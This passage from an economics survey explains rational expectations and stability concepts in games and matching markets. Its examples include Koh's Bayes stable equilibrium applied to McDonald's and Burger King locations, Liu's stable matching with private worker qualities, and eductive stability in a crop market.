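If a thousand people play, and each cares about the proportion of others who make the same choice, the problem almost disappears. About two-thirds choose computer I, and the chance that fewer than half do is tiny, so extroverts can rely on being in the majority and introverts on being in the minority. Kalai proves that, under certain conditions, the chance that anyone could gain more than a given small amount by switching shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) extends this result to games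 where people move in sequence, make announcements or revise their choices several times.

One of the conditions is that no single player has much effect on anyone else's payoff. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) illustrate this in *Large Games* with people deciding whether to stay at home during a pandemic. Suppose staying at home pays 0.4, and going out pays 1 minus the proportion of other people who are out. In equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 0.6. If there are 10,001 people, the proportion of others who are out is usually within 0.01 of 0.6, so anyone who learns the proportion can gain only about 0.01 by switching. If there are two people and both go out, each gets zero and could gain 0.4 by switching to staying at home.

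Kalai gives an example where having many players does not help. One player is an expert who is equally likely to prefer either computer, and everyone else wants to match the expert's choice. If the others choose at random, about half regret their choice, however many there are. This is like chain 2's position, where one player knows something that matters to the others.

Kalai's theorem also assumes that players' private information is independent, so in a large group it averages out and players can predict the overall result in advance. The theorem is good evidence that players in many large games have little to regret, but only because they learn little from the result. In Radner's markets, many traders have signals about the same asset, so their combined behaviour can reveal something new.

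| Approach | What players know when they decide whether to change |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Their own signal |
| Green and Laffont | Their own signal and everyone's messages |
| Minelli and Polemarchakis, Minehart and Scotchmer | Their own signal and the others' actions |
| Koh | Their own signal and the full list of actions |
| Kalai | Everyone's signals and actions |

### Can players respond to simultaneous moves?

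If two chains choose at the same time, chain 2 cannot base its decision on seeing chain 1 enter. If chain 2 waits to see what chain 1 does, the choices are not simultaneous, and the game should specify who moves first. Kalai (2002) raises this problem in a draft of *Large Robust Games*. He notes that game theory separates what players know before they act from what they learn too late to use, whereas a rational expectations equilibrium mixes the two and only requires a fixed point.

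Koh answers that the equilibrium describes a steady state, in which players have already seen one another's actions and could still change their own. The condition applies to shops already open, so it does not matter who opened first. Suppose both chains start at a bad site. Chain 1 leaves, chain 2 sees this and leaves too, and neither comes back. If both start outside a good site, chain 1 enters and chain 2 follows. Green and Laffont's negotiations are similar, since the parties talk until neither wants to change anything and only then sign.

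This makes the definition coherent, but some of the equilibria it allows may be impossible to reach. When Ann and Bob guess whether their coins match, there is a second equilibrium in which both always guess correctly. Each can work out the answer from the other's guess, so neither wants to change, but each could have got the answer only from the other. They could reach this equilibrium if they showed each other their coins, but if they see only each other's guesses, they both start at ½ and stay there.

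Minelli and Polemarchakis accept that their equilibrium may not adequately summarize how people reveal information and learn from it. The two-chain equilibrium does not have this problem, because chain 1 knows whether the site is good before chain 2 acts.

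## When the equilibrium is a reasonable baseline for stable outcomes

In *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, Paul Koh argues that Radner's equilibrium is a sensible first description of choices that persist over time. He reports that if McDonald's has a restaurant in an American urban neighbourhood, there is a 95 percent chance that it still has one there three years later. For Burger King, the chance is 92 percent. Airlines also tend to keep flying the same routes, and large exporters tend to stay in the same foreign markets.

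### From a lasting outcome to the equilibrium condition

Koh calls a list of actions a stable outcome if no player wants to deviate from it alone, given what that player believes about the state. If Eᵢ is the expected value under player i's beliefs, the list a is stable when

Eᵢ[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ Eᵢ[uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω)]

for every player i and every alternative action aᵢ′. Players do not have to predict the others' actions, a₋ᵢ, because they can see them.

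If players can see an outcome and could easily change it, but don't, the outcome must satisfy this condition given whatever they believe. That alone rules out little, because players could believe anything. For example, if chain 2 in the two-chain game were convinced that every site is bad, it would be content to stay out of all of them. So the argument also has to restrict beliefs. Sensible beliefs should take into account both the player's own signal and everyone's actions, interpreted through an outcome function.

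In a rational expectations equilibrium, every list of actions that can occur is stable under the beliefs that players form from their own signals and the list itself. If the state and the signals stay the same, no player has a reason to change their action. A Bayes Nash equilibrium does not guarantee a stable outcome, since players like chain 2 can regret their choices once they see the actions.

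This argument works only if players can see one another's actions and easily revise their own. The state must also last, and the players must share a correct outcome function.

### Cases where the argument fails

Suppose chain 1 runs delivery kitchens with no sign on the door. Chain 2 can't tell which sites have a kitchen, so it continues to treat good and bad sites alike and enters none. This Bayes Nash outcome could last for years.

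Now suppose chain 2 can see chain 1's shops, but opening a shop costs 1.5. If the game's payoffs are long-run profits, chain 2 knows it would earn 1 at any site where chain 1 is open, which would not cover the cost. It stays out even though it has learned everything it can. If it already had a shop at such a site, it would keep it, so who is in the market depends partly on who was there before.

Koh assumes that such costs are small compared with long-run profits. His evidence for fast food includes a 2021 McDonald's document for prospective franchisees, which puts average annual sales at about $3.5 million per restaurant and the cost of signs, seating, equipment and decor at $1 million to $1.6 million. Owners can resell some of this equipment or use it elsewhere. But the document does not report profits, which are much smaller than sales. Koh also cites *Identification and Estimation of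 Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020), which studies the same two chains in the UK and estimates that entry costs are small relative to annual profits before fixed costs. The persistence of restaurants doesn't show that the costs are small, because high costs of opening and closing would also make restaurants persist.

Chain 2 can use what it learns from a rival's shop only if the site stays good. If each site's quality changed at random every year, chain 2 could learn nothing about this year from last year's shops. Hara, Ito and Koh (2024), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*, study Starbucks and Dunkin' in the US using a model in which firms pay to enter a market and the conditions they cannot observe directly are likewise drawn afresh each period. Under the standard assumption that each chain knows only its own conditions,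 the estimates suggest that Starbucks loses from having Dunkin' nearby while Dunkin' gains from having Starbucks nearby. When Hara and colleagues leave open what else the chains might know, they cannot tell whether either effect is positive or negative.

They redraw the hidden conditions each period partly for convenience. If those conditions lasted, each firm would have to make inferences from the whole history of its rival's choices, which quickly becomes too hard to compute. So Koh's 2023 model assumes that hidden conditions are permanent, and the later model assumes that they are independent from one period to the next. The quality of a real site probably changes slowly, so the permanent version is more plausible over a few years than over a few decades.

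Players may also have the wrong outcome function. Koh considers the case where each player has their own outcome function, and suggests that it should at least agree with what the player observes and give them no reason to deviate. He argues that this makes it hard to model players who process information badly.

In the two-chain game, however, a serious mistake can pass both tests. Suppose chain 2 thinks chain 1 picks half the sites at random. It sees chain 1 at half the sites, as it expects. At those sites, it expects to earn ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1 by following. At the others, it expects ½ × 3 − ½ × 3 = 0, so it has no reason to enter there either. Chain 2 therefore never opens a shop and never finds out it is wrong. It would discover the mistake if it could see chain 1's profits or tried a few sites itself.

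*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026) reviews a theory of this type of mistake, in which players group situations together and know only how others behave on average within each group. Chain 2 groups good and bad sites together, so it knows how often chain 1 opens but not that this depends on the site.

Some evidence suggests that real firms misjudge their rivals. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018) review studies of competition among firms with biased beliefs and find that allowing for the bias can change conclusions about a market's efficiency. Aguirregabiria and Magesan developed a test of whether firms' beliefs about their rivals match what the rivals do. In their UK data, the number of McDonald's restaurants in an area had almost no effect on whether Burger King opened a new one, which is hard to explain if the chains compete and understand each other. Burger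 King could also be learning from McDonald's choice of locations. A nearby McDonald's means more competition but also suggests that the location is good, and the two effects might cancel out.

### When an outsider does not know what the players know

An economist studying two restaurant chains can see where their restaurants are, but usually not what market research they have. The economist can't try every possibility for what the chains know, because there are infinitely many. Koh instead specifies the minimum that the players know, called the baseline information, and allows them to have any additional information.

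To do this, he imagines a mediator who knows the state and every player's signal and publicly recommends a list of actions. The mediator's rule, σ, gives the probability σ(a|ω, s) of recommending the list a when the state is ω and the joint signal is s. Unlike an outcome function, which can depend only on the players' signals, σ can also depend on the state. The rule is a Bayes stable equilibrium if every player is always willing to follow the recommendation after seeing the whole list and their own signal.

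Let ψ(ω) be the prior probability of the state and π(s|ω) the probability of the joint signal in that state. By Bayes' rule, a player who has signal sᵢ and sees the list a gives each state a probability proportional to ψ(ω)π(s|ω)σ(a|ω, s), added up over the signals the others might have. To turn these numbers into probabilities, we would divide them by their total. That total is the same whichever action the player is considering, so we can leave it out. The condition is then

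Σ ψ(ω) π(s|ω) σ(a|ω, s) [uᵢ(a, ω) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

for every player i, signal sᵢ, list a and alternative action aᵢ′. The sum covers all states ω and all signals the other players might have. Like the condition for an outcome function, this one is linear, so linear programming can find a solution if there is one.

For example, suppose an analyst of the two-chain game will not assume that either chain knows anything about the sites. Let g be the probability that the mediator tells chain 1 to open alone at a good site, and b the same probability at a bad site. Good and bad sites are equally common. Chain 1 is willing to open if 3g − 3b ≥ 0, and chain 2 is willing to stay out if g − 3b ≤ 0. So b must lie between g/3 and g.

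One solution is g = 1 and b = 1/3. Chain 1 opens at every good site and a third of the bad ones, and chain 2 never opens. This outcome was not stable when chain 1 knew every site's quality, but it is stable if chain 1 relies on a survey that rates every good site and a third of the bad ones as good.

An analyst who saw chain 1 alone at two-thirds of the sites could explain it this way, but not if they assumed that chain 1 always knows a site's quality. Under that assumption, the only equilibrium has both chains at half the sites.

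### Why this covers every case of richer information

Koh proves that the Bayes stable equilibria for some baseline information produce exactly the same set of joint distributions over states, baseline signals and actions as the rational expectations equilibria that could arise if the players had at least that information.

A Bayes stable equilibrium can be turned into a rational expectations equilibrium by giving the players more information. They receive the mediator's recommended list of actions as an additional public signal, and the outcome function is that they play this list. Seeing the actions then gives them no information beyond the signal. They were willing to follow the recommendation, so they do not want to deviate after seeing the actions.

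In a rational expectations equilibrium where players have additional signals, the action in the list is at least as good as any alternative for each additional signal that a player might receive. It is therefore also at least as good on average across those signals. A player with only the baseline information would then be willing to take it, which is the condition for a Bayes stable equilibrium.

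In the first half of the proof, the additional signal is an announcement of exactly what everyone should do. So the theorem guarantees that some information would support the outcome, but firms may have no realistic way to get it. An analyst can rule out some of these cases by assuming that players have more baseline information. This gives players more ways to spot profitable deviations, so the set of equilibria cannot grow.

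### Private recommendations and Bayes correlated equilibrium

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris had already used a mediator to describe all the Bayes Nash equilibria that richer information could produce. In their Bayes correlated equilibrium, the mediator tells each player privately what to do, and players do not see what the others have been told. The condition is the same as Koh's, except that the sum also covers the other players' actions:

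Σ ψ(ω) π(s|ω) σ(a|ω, s) [uᵢ(a, ω) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

for every player i, signal sᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative action aᵢ′, now adding over ω, s₋ᵢ and a₋ᵢ.

Each of these inequalities is the sum of several of Koh's, so every Bayes stable equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium, but some Bayes correlated equilibria are not Bayes stable. Suppose the mediator tells chain 1 to open at all good sites and no bad ones, and always tells chain 2 to stay out. If chain 2 hears only its own instruction, it learns nothing, expects to lose 1 by entering, and obeys. If it also hears chain 1's instruction, it learns which sites are good and wants to enter them.

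The two approaches differ even with complete information. In matching pennies, a mediator can toss two coins and privately tell each player which side to show. Both are willing to obey because neither knows what the other will do. Koh's approach rules this out because it allows only pure Nash outcomes when everyone knows the state.

Which one to use depends on whether players can still act after seeing what the others did. Most applied work so far has used private recommendations. *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) assumes only that players know their own payoffs and the distribution of their opponents' payoffs. Morris and Ui (2025) use a restricted version of Bayes correlated equilibrium for an analyst who can approximate each player's beliefs but does not know how those beliefs are correlated across players.

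Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, describe Koh's concept as a refinement but use the older concept in their study of US airlines. They test whether an airline with a hub at one end of a route knows its competitors' profit conditions as well as its own. Using data on 1,810 routes from early 2019, they reject the hypothesis that it does in 7 of 16 types of market, or in 2 of 16 under a stricter correction for multiple tests.

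Their answer depends on airlines choosing before they see what their competitors do. If an airline knows its own profit conditions, can see who else is flying and can still change its decision, it does not need to know its competitors' profit conditions. Under Koh's assumptions, the data would therefore look the same whether or not hub airlines had the advantage of knowing those conditions.

### McDonald's and Burger King

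Koh applies his method to 54,940 urban census tracts in the contiguous United States in 2010. Of these, 74 percent had neither a McDonald's nor a Burger King, 15 percent had only McDonald's, 6 percent had only Burger King, and 5 percent had both. Fast food seems a good fit for the theory, because restaurants tend to stay put and competitors are known to have opened next to McDonald's to benefit from its market research.

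In the model, a chain's profit depends on whether its rival is present, on features of the neighbourhood, and on local conditions the analyst cannot see. The neighbourhood features include income, the number of places to eat and drink, and whether residents live far from a supermarket. Profit also depends on how far away the chain's headquarters are and whether it has other restaurants nearby. These last two factors affect the rival only through the chain's own decisions, which helps to separate the effects of competition from those of a good location.

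Koh sorts the tracts into 128 types. For any candidate values of the model's parameters, a computer checks whether some equilibrium could produce the frequencies observed in each type, allowing for sampling error. The estimated set contains all the values that pass.

He does this under three baseline assumptions about what the chains know. The table shows the estimated effect of each chain's presence on the other's profit, measured in standard deviations of the unseen local conditions.

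| Least that the chains know | Recommendations | Effect of Burger King on McDonald's | Effect of McDonald's on Burger King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Public | −1.83 to 1.62 | −1.81 to 1.22 |
| Nothing | Private | −4.83 to 1.92 | −3.84 to 3.33 |
| McDonald's knows its own conditions | Public | −0.89 to −0.14 | −1.19 to −0.25 |
| McDonald's knows its own conditions | Private | −4.85 to −0.17 | −3.98 to 0.72 |
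| Both know their own conditions | Public | No values fit | No values fit |
| Both know their own conditions | Private | −4.85 to −2.11 | −3.38 to −1.03 |

Koh can't tell whether the chains help or hurt each other if he assumes nothing about what they know. If he assumes that McDonald's knows its own local conditions and that Burger King may know nothing, he finds that each chain loses from the other's presence, that both earn more where supermarkets are far away, and that their unseen local conditions are positively correlated. Burger King can learn something useful about its own prospects from where McDonald's opens only if those conditions are correlated.

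When both chains know at least their own conditions, no parameter values fit the data. With this baseline, Koh's equilibrium gives the same outcomes as pure Nash equilibrium with complete information, so that common model doesn't fit the data either. Koh concludes that the usual assumption about information may be too strong, if the rest of the model, such as the form of the profits, is correct.

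But with private recommendations, some values fit under the same assumption about information. The data therefore reject only the combination of well-informed chains and stable outcomes. Burger King may not know its local conditions, or it may know them and keep some restaurants open only because closing is expensive. Koh also tried a weaker assumption, in which each chain knows the part of its conditions that is specific to it but may not know the part that both share, and some values then fit. This supports his reading, although a weaker assumption is generally easier to fit.

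Public recommendations narrow the estimates by an amount that depends on what Koh assumes about information. Koh measures the size of each estimated set by multiplying together the lengths of the ranges for all twelve parameters. By this measure, the set is at most 5 percent as large as it is with private recommendations, but a small reduction in each of twelve ranges is enough to make the product much smaller. When Koh assumes nothing about information, the ratio is 5 percent and the typical range is still about four-fifths as long. When McDonald's knows its own conditions, the typical range is a little over a quarter as long, which is a large improvement.

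The edges of these ranges are approximate. For example, when McDonald's knows its own conditions, the public range for the effect of Burger King ends at −0.14, and the private range ends at −0.17. In theory, the public range must lie inside the private one, so the computer search must have missed some values.

Koh uses the estimates to predict how nearby supermarkets would affect McDonald's presence in 185 poor urban tracts in Mississippi. McDonald's was in 30 percent of these tracts. Under the assumption that McDonald's knows its own conditions, the model predicts that it would be in 4 to 23 percent, a fall of at least 7 percentage points. With private recommendations, the predicted range is 0 to 67 percent, so McDonald's might even expand. The stability assumption therefore allows Koh to predict the direction of the change, so it matters whether the assumption is right.

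### What the baseline leaves out

Suppose two restaurant chains are considering a town that can support only one restaurant. Each chain earns 2 if it is there alone and loses 1 if both are there, and both chains know this. Either chain having the town to itself is a stable outcome. The theory predicts that the town will have one restaurant, but not which chain will own it. That may depend on which chain arrived first.

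This does not prevent an analyst from estimating the model. If Burger King came first in some towns and McDonald's in others, the overall pattern is a mixture of two equilibria, which is itself an equilibrium. Koh can therefore study all the towns together without knowing their histories. But his predictions must also allow for every possible history. For Burger King in Mississippi, the predicted share of tracts after the change ranges from 0 to 72 percent.

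Other games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium of this kind, so the theory provides no baseline for them. Koh gives no general conditions for existence, so analysts have to check each game separately. The usual existence proofs rely on choices that can vary continuously, so they don't cover a firm's decision to enter a market or stay out. The burger study avoids the problem when the two chains affect each other in the same direction, because the game then always has a pure Nash equilibrium.

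The theory also ignores what players learned on the way to the outcome. Suppose two sites are empty today. A rival opened a shop at one last year and closed it within months, while nobody has tried the other. A chain that had been watching would be more wary of the first site, but an outcome function uses only the current actions, which are the same at both. Koh acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, made to keep the theory simple, and describes a non-cooperative foundation for his equilibrium as an open problem.

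The theory also doesn't explain how players learned the outcome function. QuantEcon's *Rational Learning and Rational Expectations* raises the same question about prices. It notes that Margaret Bray and David Kreps answer only a narrower question in their well-known model of learning, because people in the model already know which prices would go with each possible version of the economy.

Jeong (2025), in *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, criticises Koh and others for treating firms' information as given. In Jeong's model, firms decide how much to spend on information about their own profits, and more precise information costs more. When the model is applied to US airlines, low-cost carriers appear to buy less precise information than other airlines do. But firms in the model choose without seeing what their rivals do, so it cannot capture how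 copying affects the decision to do research.

Suppose neither chain in the two-chain game knows anything about the sites at first, and chain 1 can buy a perfect survey for 1 per site. Without the survey, opening everywhere earns chain 1 nothing on average. With it, chain 1 earns 1.5 per site before paying for the survey if chain 2 cannot see where it opens, but only 0.5 if chain 2 can see and follow. Chain 1 would therefore buy the survey only if it could keep its shops hidden. As in Grossman's paradox about prices, players may not buy information if everyone else can learn it from what they do.

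## Stable matching when some participants' qualities are private

Koh took the idea of an outcome function from matching theory, which studies markets such as those for jobs and marriage. If everyone knows everyone's qualities, a match between workers and firms is stable when nobody would rather be alone and no worker and firm would both gain by leaving their current partners for each other. If workers and firms can also agree on any salary, a stable match produces the largest possible total surplus.

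A worker who wants a new job needs the new employer to agree, whereas a chain can open a shop without anyone's permission. An employer who cannot see the worker's quality has to ask why this worker would accept this salary and why nobody has moved already. Liu (2020), in *Stability and Bayesian Consistency in Two-Sided Markets*, answers both questions by adapting Radner's forecast function.

### Two restaurants and two cooks

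Suppose a hotel and a café each employ one cook. Everyone knows how good Dana is. Eli is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and only he knows which. The cooks care only about pay, except that an unskilled Eli would find the hotel kitchen stressful and need an extra $3,000 a month to work there.

| Cook | Produces at the hotel | Produces at the café | Extra pay needed at the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
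| Dana | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Eli, if skilled | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Eli, if unskilled | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Liu's matching function specifies who works where, and at what salary, for each possible list of the workers' qualities. Everyone knows the function and sees the resulting jobs and salaries. Suppose it always puts Dana at the hotel and Eli at the café, each on a salary of 1. The hotel then earns 5 and learns nothing about Eli, because he would be at the café whether or not he was skilled. It still believes he has an even chance of being skilled. Liu calls this the hotel's on-path belief, meaning its belief when nobody deviates.

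On that belief, the hotel would expect Eli to produce 5. He will not leave the café for 1 or less, so the hotel would expect to earn less than 4 from him and would keep Dana. But if the hotel offers him 2, a skilled Eli would accept and an unskilled Eli would refuse, so the hotel should expect to earn 10 − 2 = 8 if he accepts. The hotel and a skilled Eli would both gain from the move, so the match is not stable. The hotel's off-path belief is what it believes about Eli given that he would accept.

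Under a second function, a skilled Eli works at the hotel for 3 while Dana works at the café for 1. If Eli is unskilled, the jobs and salaries are the same as under the first function. This second function is stable. The hotel earns 7 from a skilled Eli and could earn at most 5 from Dana, and the café would have to pay more than 3 to get him back. When Eli is at the café, the hotel knows that he is unskilled and does not want him. The arrangement with Dana at the hotel and Eli at the café was unstable under the first function, but it is stable under the second because it now shows that Eli is unskilled.

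To state the condition in general, let M be the matching function, t the list of workers' qualities, and x the jobs and salaries that everyone sees. Let D be the set of lists for which worker i would gain by moving to firm j at salary q. Worker i would produce bᵢⱼ there, and the firm currently employs worker k at salary pₖ. The firm gains from the move if

E[bᵢⱼ | M(t) = x, t ∈ D] − q > max{0, E[bₖⱼ | M(t) = x, t ∈ D] − pₖ}.

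The firm also re-estimates its current worker's quality, because one worker's wish to move can reveal something about another's quality if the two are correlated. The matching function is stable if no such move would benefit both the firm and the worker, and nobody would rather be unmatched.

### What Bayesian consistency rules out

The formula uses beliefs that Liu calls Bayesian consistent. Firms start from a common prior and apply Bayes' rule to what they see, and a firm considering a move also takes into account that the worker must gain from it. Liu's basic definition of stability does not require such beliefs. Under the first function, the hotel could therefore keep Dana because it believed that anyone who accepted 2 must be unskilled, even though an unskilled Eli would lose by accepting.

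Consistency also prevents firms from drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. In another of Liu's examples, a worker who cares only about pay produces 2 at firm 1. He has one of two skills. One lets him produce 5 at firm 2 and nothing at firm 3, and the other does the reverse. If firms 2 and 3 agree on the odds of each skill, at least one of them expects him to produce 2.5 or more and can outbid firm 1. He could stay at firm 1 only if each of them thought he had the skill that suits the other.

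### Existence and efficiency

A stable matching function with consistent beliefs always exists. One can construct it by choosing, for each list of qualities, a match that would be stable if everyone knew the list. If two lists lead to the same jobs and salaries, no pair could gain under either list, so no pair can gain on average.

Radner's markets are not guaranteed to have an equilibrium. In the version of the two-asset market that had none, the uninformed trader could have learned the state by seeing the trades as well as the price. Liu attributes the easy existence proof for stable matching to the fact that everyone sees who is matched with whom.

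A stable match may not be the best one given facts that only some people know. Liu therefore calls a matching function Bayesian efficient if no other match would have a higher expected surplus given what everyone can infer from the outcome. He proves that stable functions with consistent beliefs are efficient in this sense if workers' private qualities do not affect how much they like each job. Whether a worker accepts an offer then does not depend on his quality, so his acceptance reveals nothing about it. The result also holds if a worker's quality changes his own payoff by the same amount at every firm, provided that all workers have jobs.

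Efficiency can fail when someone is unemployed. Suppose a firm can hire Fay, who produces 4 and needs a salary of at least 3, or Gus, who is equally likely to be able or weak. An able Gus produces 8 and needs 4, while a weak Gus produces 1 and needs 2. Hiring Gus would create an average surplus of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, compared with 1 for Fay. But a salary high enough for an able Gus also attracts a weak one, so the firm would expect to earn at most 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 from Gus. It can earn 1 by paying Fay 3, so it keeps her.

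A trial shift could solve this problem. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025) lets a worker and a firm obtain credible information about each other before they leave their current partners. If tests are perfect and free, the stable matches are the same as when everyone knows everything. The firm could then pay an able Gus 4.5 and earn 3.5.

### Prices and consent

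Liu also defines a rational expectations competitive equilibrium for matching, which follows Radner more closely. Every pair of worker and firm has a salary, including pairs who do not work together. Workers and firms see the match and all the salaries, draw the right inferences, and take the salaries as given. In equilibrium, nobody wants to switch to another partner at the salary set for that pair, whether or not that partner would agree.

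Competitive equilibrium gives the same matches as pairwise stability when information is complete, but the two can differ when qualities are private. For example, it is stable for the firm to hire Fay regardless of Gus's ability, but this cannot be a competitive equilibrium. If the stated salary for Gus is above 2, he wants the job at least when he is weak. If it is 2 or less, the firm wants to hire him because it expects to earn at least 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, without considering that he would refuse.

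The reverse can happen when the better worker is easier to attract. Suppose Fay now produces 9 and earns 4, so the firm makes 5. Gus either produces 8 and needs 2, or produces nothing and needs 3. If his stated salary is 1, he does not want the job, and the firm expects only 4 − 1 = 3 from him, so hiring Fay is a competitive equilibrium. This outcome is not stable, because the firm could offer Gus 2.5, which he would accept only if he were productive, and earn 5.5.

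A firm learns from the stated salaries only what everyone can infer from the outcome. When it makes an offer, it also learns from the worker's consent, which can be good or bad news about the worker. Competitive equilibria are always Bayesian efficient because anyone in an inefficient match could gain by switching, even without the information from consent. They are not necessarily better overall than stable matches, because a stable match may reveal different information.

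Radner's condition specifies what people should believe when they see the equilibrium outcome, but not what a firm should believe about a worker who would leave that outcome to join it. Radner did not need to specify the latter, since his traders can change their orders at the going price without anyone's consent, and Koh considers only players who deviate alone. A theory of matching needs an additional assumption about these beliefs, and its predictions can depend on which assumption is used. Liu also considers firms that assume the best or the worst about workers who are willing to move. In the example where Fay produces 4, a firm that assumed the best would offer Gus 4.1, expecting to earn 3.9, and Fay would lose her job.

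Larger groups can reveal still more. Liu gives an example with two workers and two firms. Each worker is equally likely to be a good fit or a misfit at their current firm, independently of the other worker. The table shows payoffs at current salaries, with the worker's first and the firm's second.

| Worker | Stays | Moves to the other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit | 1, 7 | −2, 0 |
| Misfit | 0, −1 | 1, 1 |

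Each firm expects 3 from its own worker. A worker and a new firm would have at most 2 to share, so no pair will break up the match. But suppose someone proposes that the workers swap jobs at the same salaries. Only misfits would agree, so if both workers agree, each firm learns that its own worker is costing it 1 and that the other worker would bring in 1. Both firms then accept. Under complete information, by contrast, if no pair can break a match, no larger group can either.

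If firms also have private qualities, each side has to learn from the other's willingness to deviate. *Cooperative Analysis of Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2023) distinguishes a weak requirement from a strong one. The weak requirement is that each side's beliefs fit the partner's willingness to deviate. The strong requirement is that each side's willingness also depend on the other's.

### How a market might reach a stable match

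Defining a stable match and showing that people could reach it are separate tasks, as Liu (2023) notes in *Matching with Incomplete Information*. With complete information, people can reach one by trial and error. *Fragile Stable Matchings* (2024) describes the leading model, in which a randomly chosen pair leave their partners for each other if both would gain, and this repeats with other pairs. The process is certain to reach a stable match eventually, even if people know little about one another's preferences.

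Chen and Hu (2020), in *Learning by matching*, extended this process to workers with private qualities. Pairs rematch at random while firms update what they know. From any starting point, the process reaches, with probability one, a match that is stable given what the firms have learned. Chen and Hu (2024), in *Bayesian stable states*, prove that a decentralised process also converges when firms use Liu's Bayesian beliefs, which the 2020 model does not include. It ends in what they call a Bayesian stable market state, which consists of the match, the salaries and what each firm knows. In this state, firms learn nothing new from the fact that nobody moves.

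In the restaurant market, suppose Dana starts at the hotel and Eli at the café, each paid 1. If Eli is skilled, he can move to the hotel for 2, which reveals his skill, and the café can then hire Dana. If he is unskilled, no pair gains by moving, so the jobs stay the same. The hotel can then infer that Eli is unskilled because he doesn't move.

The firms in this process do not need to know a matching function in advance, which makes it a more plausible route to Liu's equilibrium than assuming that they do. But the model in *Lone Wolves and Lattices in Bayesian Matching with Transfers* (Li 2026) still assumes that firms share a common prior, see every match and salary, and know which workers' qualities each of the other firms can tell apart. To interpret an acceptance, firms must also know how much a worker of each quality would like each job.

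Workers may also have a reason to hide their quality. Suppose a worker either produces 5 at no cost or produces 12 at a cost of 10. Liu shows that in a market like this, a stable function must employ him in both cases. The salary cannot be the same in both, because the firm would pay at most the average output of 8.5 and the high-cost worker would refuse. So the low-cost worker earns at most 5, the high-cost worker earns at least 10, and the low-cost worker would like to pass for the high-cost one. Liu replies that stability describes where a longer interaction ends. He cites a bargaining model by Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang in which the high-cost worker must wait for the higher salary, so the low-cost worker prefers to settle early.

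Convergence also does not determine which stable state the market will reach. Li shows that a worker can be at different firms in two stable outcomes even when the firms know the same things in both. For example, suppose a worker is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type produces 8 at firm A and bears a cost of 2 there, but produces nothing and bears no cost at firm B. For the second type, the firms are reversed.

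If the worker is at A for a salary of 2, A expects to earn 4 − 2 = 2. A small offer from B would attract only the first type, who produces nothing there. To attract the second type, B would have to pay more than 4, which is more than the worker's average output. So he stays at A. He would also have stayed at B if he had started there on the same salary.

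## Whether common knowledge of rationality leads players to the equilibrium

Radner's definition requires every trader to use the correct forecast function, and a natural objection is that no trader could work it out. In the land market, the right prices are 60 after a good survey and 20 after a bad one. To calculate them, an outsider has to know how much land everyone else will want at each price. The other outsiders' orders depend on what they infer from the price, which depends on what they think everyone else infers from it. The outsider can work out those orders only if the model, everyone's rationality and the fact that the market clears are all common knowledge.

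Equilibrium in an ordinary market requires people to know far less. Morris (1995), in *Justifying Rational Expectations*, points out that if people know the price and what the goods are worth to them, and each buys the best bundle they can afford, then any price that clears the market is a competitive equilibrium price. They need not know anything about each other. When people learn from prices, the definition of equilibrium looks much the same, but Morris argues that its elegance hides "a radical change in assumptions."

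Few people could reason as far as common knowledge requires. Even if they could, they might not all arrive at the same forecast function.

### The crop market

In 1992, Roger Guesnerie asked when reasoning alone would lead farmers to the equilibrium price in Muth's crop market. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni restate his example in *Expectational coordination in a class of economic models* (2007). The many small farmers in the example all know one another's costs and the buyers' demand.

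As before, we measure prices as deviations from normal, but this time we ignore the weather. If farmers on average expect a price of pᵉ, the actual price is −(γ/β)pᵉ, where γ measures how strongly farmers respond to the price they expect and β how strongly buyers respond to the actual price. Suppose that γ/β is 0.5 and that it is common knowledge that the price will be within 8 of normal. Every farmer then expects a price within 8 of normal, so the average expectation is also within 8, and the actual price must be within 4. All the farmers can work this out, so it is now common knowledge that the price will be within 4 of normal. Repeating the argument narrows the range to within 2 of normal, then 1, and so on, and only the normal price is never ruled out.

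If γ/β is 1.5, expectations within 8 of normal can produce any price within 12 of normal. Every price in the original band is still possible, so farmers can't rule any of them out by reasoning. A farmer can rationally expect a price 6 above normal if he thinks the others expect 4 below, and they can rationally expect that if they think everyone else expects 2.67 above, and so on.

Game theorists call an action rationalizable if it survives this kind of elimination. An equilibrium is eductively stable if it is the only outcome consistent with common knowledge of rationality and of the model. The normal price is the equilibrium in both versions of the crop market, but it is eductively stable only in the first. The ratio γ/β also determines whether price swings die out in the cobweb model, but farmers there adjust from year to year instead of doing all their reasoning before they plant, as they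 do here.

Desgranges and Gauthier (2008) show in *Stabilizing through Poor Information* that better-informed farmers can make coordination harder. Suppose γ/β is 0.4 in years when exporters buy part of the crop and 1.2 in years when they don't, with both kinds of year equally likely. If no farmer knows which kind of year it is, each has a single expectation for both, so the average ratio of 0.8 applies and the band shrinks. If every farmer knows, the band grows in years without exporters. Under their condition, reasoning leads to the equilibrium only if fewer than 62.5 percent of farmers know. Uninformed farmers are easier to predict because they respond less to what they think others expect.

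### Reasoning about what a price reveals

These farmers choose before they see the price, so they cannot learn from it. *Eductively Stable Transmission of Information through Prices* (Desgranges and Guesnerie, 2004) reviews markets in which traders can learn from the price. In one, each trader submits a schedule of how many units she will buy at each price, and the schedules together determine a market-clearing price.

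Suppose an asset's payoff is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each of many traders sees the payoff plus an independent error. Supply is random, also with a variance of 1, and traders' risk aversion is 1. The slope of a trader's demand schedule is the number of units by which her order falls when the price rises by 1.

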